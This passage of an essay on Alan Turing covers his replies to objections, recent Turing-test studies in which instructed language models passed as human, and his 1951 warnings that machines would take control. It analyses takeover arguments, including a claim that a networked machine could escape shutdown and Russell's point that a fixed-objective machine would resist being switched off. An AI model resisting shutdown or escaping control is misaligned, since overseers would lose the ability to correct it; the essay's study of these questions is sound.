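Turing replied that if the only way to prove that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to prove that another person thinks is to be that person. Anyone who applied this standard consistently would have to believe in no mind but their own. In practice, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends its sonnet. Asked why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, the machine answers that "spring"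 wouldn't scan. It agrees that a winter's day would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss answers of this quality as an easy contrivance.

The examination is a stronger part of the reply than the argument about other minds. Turing says examiners use this method to find out whether a pupil really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". This suggests that he took good answers as evidence of something behind them, a view that James Moor later developed and Proudfoot rejects. The argument about other minds is weaker because people have more to go on with each other than conversation. They share the same kind of body and brain, and know from their own case what such a brain can do. Turing admitted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

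Sunday Grève has also worked on a related argument, which he calls the biological objection, and he names John Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle among its defenders. The objection is that having a mind in precisely the way a human being does requires being alive, and machines are not alive. In a 2023 paper, "Artificial Forms of Life", he argues that asking whether AI with this kind of mind is a contradiction in terms comes down to asking whether life could be artificial. The objection's second premise then looks less secure, because it is true of today's machines but may not be true of every machine that people could build. Sunday Grève and Yu defend the answer "yes" in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*

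Turing had anticipated part of this. He noted that biologists might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, but said nobody would call this constructing a thinking machine, and he let only digital computers into the game. So even if artificial life is possible, the biological objection may still apply to the machines Turing had in mind. Defending them means attacking the premise that minds require life. Turing gave some reasons to doubt that the brain's material is what matters. He concluded that electricity has no theoretical importance, since Babbage's Analytical Engine would have been universal using only wheels and cards. He also said on the radio that nobody was interested in the brain's having "the consistency of cold porridge". These remarks are persuasive about computation, but a defender of the biological objection would answer that being alive is different from being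 electrical or soft. Turing offered no argument about life itself.

### Machines that pass

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment close to the 1950 game. A human judge exchanged messages with a person and a language model at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The models' results appear in InternetUA's *73% людей не розпізнали ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

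| Contestant | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 56% |
| ELIZA (a 1960s chatbot) | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 21% |

The two leading models had instructions to play a young introvert who spends a lot of time online, uses slang and writes in short, unfinished sentences. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* that PNAS published the study on 19 May 2026 and that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

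GPT-4.5 easily meets Turing's forecast for 2000, about 25 years late. Judges identified it correctly only 27% of the time, and his forecast allowed up to 70%. But ELIZA missed that threshold by only seven points, which suggests that it is easy to meet. Turing's other forecast, that a machine would need a hundred years to stand a chance, now looks too cautious, since a machine stood more than a chance 27 years before that date, at least in short conversations.

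A perfect imitation would win half the time, because the judge could not tell the machine from the person. GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time, so it matched the judges' idea of a person better than the actual people did. One judge credited it with "human vibes" and was 87% confident. Turing had considered that a machine's best strategy might be something other than behaving as a person naturally would. He thought any such effect would probably be small, but it was not small in this test.

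The persona broke none of Turing's rules, given the tricks he allowed, but it made the result less informative about thinking. A judge has little to examine when a character writes in fragments and avoids complicated language. In Turing's oral examination, the machine has to defend its choice of words line by line. An hour of such questioning would be much better evidence of whether a machine can think.

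Newer experiments use a wider range of tasks. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks, including conversation, word association and colour estimation. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. Using separate tasks lets researchers measure partial progress, which partly answers the complaint, listed by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that Turing's test is all-or-nothing. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes another 2026 study, in which seven chatbots acted as judges and spotted only three AI participants across 98 tests. That count alone is weak evidence of how human the participants seemed, because a judge who called everyone human would have spotted none.

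Few specialists now treat passing the Turing test as proof of thought. *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, by the science writer Philip Ball, reports that speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper were fairly unanimous that the test is pretty meaningless and always was. Their main reason was that people see minds everywhere, even in puppets, and that some users took ELIZA for a person. This is a good argument against relying on a chat with a single machine, but a weaker one against the 1950 game, in which a judge who sees a mind in both contestants still has to choose between them. When judges had to make that choice, they picked the human over ELIZA more than three times out of four.

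Others object to imitation as a goal. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, summarises an August 2026 article in Science whose authors want to stop measuring AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. Turing might not have objected strongly, since he acknowledged from the start that the game could be unfair to a machine that thought in its own way.

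### "Philosopher" and "first"

The simplest argument for calling Turing a philosopher, as Grève's title does, is that he published the 1950 paper in Mind, a leading philosophy journal, and devoted nearly half of it to answering nine objections. The writer Nathan Zeldes mentions in a talk on Turing's philosophical impact that Hodges's short book on Turing appeared in the series "The Great Philosophers".

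Some accounts from people who knew Turing count against calling him a philosopher. His friend Robin Gandy said that Turing intended the paper "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda", and remembered him giggling as he read parts of it aloud. A BBC producer who met Turing in 1950 found that he preferred to talk about "the mechanico-factual side". Finnestad and Neufeld (2022), in *The Accidental Philosopher and One of the Hardest Problems in the World*, point out that Turing never described himself as a philosopher and published little on philosophical matters.

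The word "accidental" fits Turing's career but is a little unfair to his paper. Wittgenstein had said that the sentence "a machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as if one had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. Turing agreed that the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, but thought he could replace it with one that had an answer. He was taking a position in a philosophical dispute and arguing for it. That is true even if the paper is "propaganda", as Gandy called it, because Turing tries to win people over largely by answering their arguments.

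Calling Turing the "first" philosopher of AI is harder to defend. Descartes argued in the *Discourse on the Method*, in 1637, that no machine could use words to express thoughts as people do. Miłkowski sees Turing as reversing this argument by making the use of language the mark of intelligence in a machine. Gonçalves adds that Turing was answering a contemporary who had quoted Descartes. Lovelace raised the question of machine originality in the 1840s. Descartes and Lovelace thus both made philosophical claims about machine intelligence long before Turing, though mostly about what machines could not do.

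Turing has a better claim to be the first to argue at length, with a theory of computation behind him, that a machine could think. However, Proudfoot writes that the first public manifesto for AI, as far as she knows, was a speech Lord Mountbatten gave in October 1946, four months before Turing's London lecture. Mountbatten told Britain's radio engineers that it was now considered possible to develop an "electronic brain", though the team working on Turing's computer had briefed him.

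## Turing's warning that machines would take control

Turing also asked what would happen to people if machines came to think. He answered in two talks from about 1951, which later writers often quote as if they were a single talk. In one he imagined people humbled by machines they could still switch off, while in the other he expected the machines to take control.

### "Can Digital Computers Think?"

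The BBC broadcast this talk on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, its highbrow radio network, and repeated it on 3 July. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) lists it third in a series by five British computer pioneers. IEEE Spectrum cites BBC estimates that about 100,000 people tuned in.

Most of *Can Digital Computers Think?* is a calm argument that a computer could in principle do what a brain does. A digital computer can imitate any machine that takes in data and prints out results, as long as someone can calculate what the machine would do. If a brain is such a machine, a computer with the right program will behave like a brain. Turing admitted that several of these assumptions could fail. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes it impossible, even in theory, to calculate what a brain would do. The computer would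 also probably need to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and nobody knew how to write the program.

Near the end, Turing turned to what he called the "irrational arguments". He said many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine simply because they didn't like it, and he could see why, since such a machine might think better than they did. Even if people kept it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would "as a species, feel greatly humbled". Pigs or rats might in theory supersede people too, but their intelligence had grown so little that nobody worried about it. Turing thought the danger from machines was closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all.

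Turing was explaining a prejudice here, but he agreed that the prospect "can give us anxiety", and he refused to comfort his listeners by naming a human trait that no machine could imitate. The only review Jones could find was by Martin Armstrong in The Listener, the BBC's weekly magazine. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused words, not because it frightened him.

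### "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory"

In this talk Turing questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine to think for them. Towards the end he considered what would follow if intelligent machines were possible. He expected great opposition to building them, on religious grounds and from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, because intellectuals would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He expected the machines to soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits". He concluded that people should expect them "to take control" at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

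In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society has destroyed its machines because a scholar convinced people that machines were evolving much faster than living things and that humans were already becoming servants to the machines. Butler had raised the idea in an 1863 essay, "Darwin Among the Machines", where he wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" (quoted in the Taipei Times, 2023). Turing's mother recalled that he was particularly fond of the novel in his late teens, and he listed its chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper.

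Turing probably gave this talk for radio, but its date is only approximate and it isn't certain that it was broadcast. According to the abstract of Copeland's edition, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, he gave it on The '51 Society, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service made in Manchester. Copeland also printed the text with the BBC's permission. Turing's Cambridge archive lists *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951) as a lecture to the '51 Society at Manchester and doesn't mention a broadcast, though it gives the network and date for *Can digital computers think?* (1951). His mother's account, *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), goes straight from his talk of May 1951 to the radio discussion of January 1952. Her omission is weak evidence, since she also places the May talk second in its series when it was third.

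### From thinking to control

Turing's argument in the lecture has four steps:

1. Machines that think are possible.
2. Once they exist, they will soon become more intelligent than people.
3. They don't die, and they can improve one another by talking.
4. At some stage, therefore, they will take control.

Turing only assumes in the lecture that thinking machines are possible, but he argues for it in the BBC talk. He thought the main thing missing was a program, and not knowing how to write one doesn't show that nobody ever will.

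Turing says little about why machines would overtake people quickly, but his design for a learning machine suggests a mechanism. The machine would keep a record of everything it had said, heard and done, indexed so that it could look up similar situations and how its earlier choices had turned out. If the precedents conflicted, it would at first follow a crude rule, such as a majority vote. Late in its education, it would probably have worked out a better rule for itself. A machine that improves its own way of choosing might well learn faster. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, its progress could slow down before it reaches human level.

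Not dying seems a smaller advantage for machines than Turing suggests, since human scholars learn from one another and pass on what they know through books and teaching. Copying would give machines a clearer advantage. In his lecture, Turing allows the mechanic to return a machine to an earlier state, and anyone who can save a machine's state can also copy it, so twenty years of schooling would have to happen only once.

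Machines could become much more intelligent than people without taking control. A chess program, for example, can beat its owner every time but can't stop the owner from turning it off. To conclude that machines will take control, Turing needs a further premise, and there are two obvious candidates.

Turing's warning partly assumes that the machines will have aims that conflict with human control. His learning machine has something like aims. Its schoolmaster has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and the machine comes to treat other conditions as desirable because they have regularly accompanied pleasure. It could therefore acquire aims that its teacher never chose. But these might be harmless, and Turing gives no reason to expect a conflict.

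Machines could also take control because people come to depend on them. People could hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until they can no longer manage without them. This could happen even if the machines didn't want anything. The scholar in Butler's *Erewhon* feared this kind of servitude, so Turing may have had it in mind when he cited the book. In his 1947 London lecture, he had already predicted that the computer would take over the work of both its "masters", who planned its instructions, and its "servants", who fed it cards. Dependence also makes an off switch less useful, because people may need the machines too much to turn them off. But people can see dependence growing and limit it, so Turing's "therefore" is too strong.

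### Pride and fear

Before 1951, Turing treated the fear of thinking machines mainly as a bad argument that they were impossible. The first objection in his 1948 report is an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He found it as much among intellectuals as among other people, and remarked that intellectuals "have more to lose". The second is a religious belief that building such machines would be "a sort of Promethean irreverence". He called both objections "purely emotional" and saw no real need to refute them.

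In 1950 Turing gave the objection from pride a new name, the "heads in the sand" objection. People who raise it find the prospect of thinking machines so awful that they prefer to believe such machines are impossible. He thought they needed to be consoled more than refuted, and suggested they look for consolation in the transmigration of souls.

Turing was right that a dreadful outcome may still be possible. But the same fear can also be a reason not to build the machines, and if they really might take control, that reason isn't purely emotional. Turing didn't weigh it in either talk. He came closer to defending the project when he answered the religious objection, saying that building a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does. That answers the charge of irreverence but doesn't address the danger.

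### Was he joking?

Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant his warning. In 2004 Copeland called Turing's vision of the future "now hackneyed" and "comic-strip stuff". People often quote only the second phrase, but Copeland immediately added that these images reveal Turing's "profound grasp" of what the universal machine could do, at a time when computers were tiny and could do only simple tasks. He seems to have been dismissing the imagery more than the thought behind it.

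Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, reads Turing's warning as "gentle mockery" of public alarm, though with a serious edge. Newspapers in the 1940s had warned that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". But Proudfoot conflates separate occasions. She presents the remark about the pig and the rat as a dry reply to the press reaction to Turing's 1949 interview in The Times, although he made the remark two years after the interview. She also attaches "take control" to the thousand-year forecast, which comes from the other talk.

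The same problem affects Oxford University Press's blog post *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which portrays Turing as a satirist of both doom and utopia. The post uses his mention of *Erewhon* as evidence that the pig and the rat in the BBC talk are ironic, but he mentioned *Erewhon* in the other talk. It also quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" and leaves out the words "but not astronomically remote". The full BBC passage still has dry humor, but its forecast and admission of anxiety are hard to take as jokes.

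Turing's reference to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* need not have been a joke. In June 1949 Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to The Times urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's work. He warned that people might have to guard against hostile machines, as the Erewhonians did. Turing may have been teasing critics like Trethowan by agreeing with them. Denis Williams, who knew Turing at Cambridge, recalled that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

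Gonçalves also thinks Turing was being ironic, but to make a serious point against intellectuals who guard their power. His best evidence is the 1947 lecture, where Turing said that the "masters" might refuse to let the computer take their jobs, and might protect themselves by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". Turing called this reaction "a very real danger". Gonçalves also suggests that Turing hoped machines educated by individuals would help spread power more evenly. This is more speculative, because Turing says nothing like it in either talk, and in the BBC talk the whole species feels humbled, not just intellectuals. Gonçalves's reading explains Turing's jokes about jobs better than it explains his conclusion that machines would take control.

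### Was it a warning?

Turing's warning was strange by present standards, because he proposed no safeguard beyond turning off the power and didn't ask anyone to stop or slow down. He ended the BBC talk by saying that trying to make a thinking machine would help people find out how they themselves think.

Two weeks earlier, BBC listeners had heard a warning closer to modern ones from Norbert Wiener, the leading American researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), Wiener said that a machine able to replace a labourer might eventually cost only hundreds of pounds, and that a few factory owners could then make a quick fortune while their former workers had no jobs. Turing warned of a much greater danger, but described it much more vaguely.

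Proudfoot thinks Turing "seemed almost to welcome" a humbling lesson for the human race. At the end of the 1950 paper, Turing did hope that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. But he could hope for that without wanting machines to rule, and neither talk clearly shows that he wanted them to.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, gave the argument a better foundation in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This gives a reason to expect machines to surpass people quickly, though it assumes that better designs don't become too hard to find. Good added that the first ultraintelligent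 machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thus left open whether people could keep control, which Turing had treated as settled. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi traces the fear of such machines to Good and the 1960s, but Turing had raised it earlier, and Butler before him.

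In Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, Turing's nephew, Sir John, argues that nobody could switch off a machine able to spread itself around the world's computer networks, and that it would have escaped the instant it was invented. He overstates the speed, since the machine would first need access to other computers that could run it, but he is right that one off switch may not be enough.

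In 2014, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Russell has since concentrated on the premise about machines' aims, which Turing left out. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. As a safeguard, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to let people switch them off.
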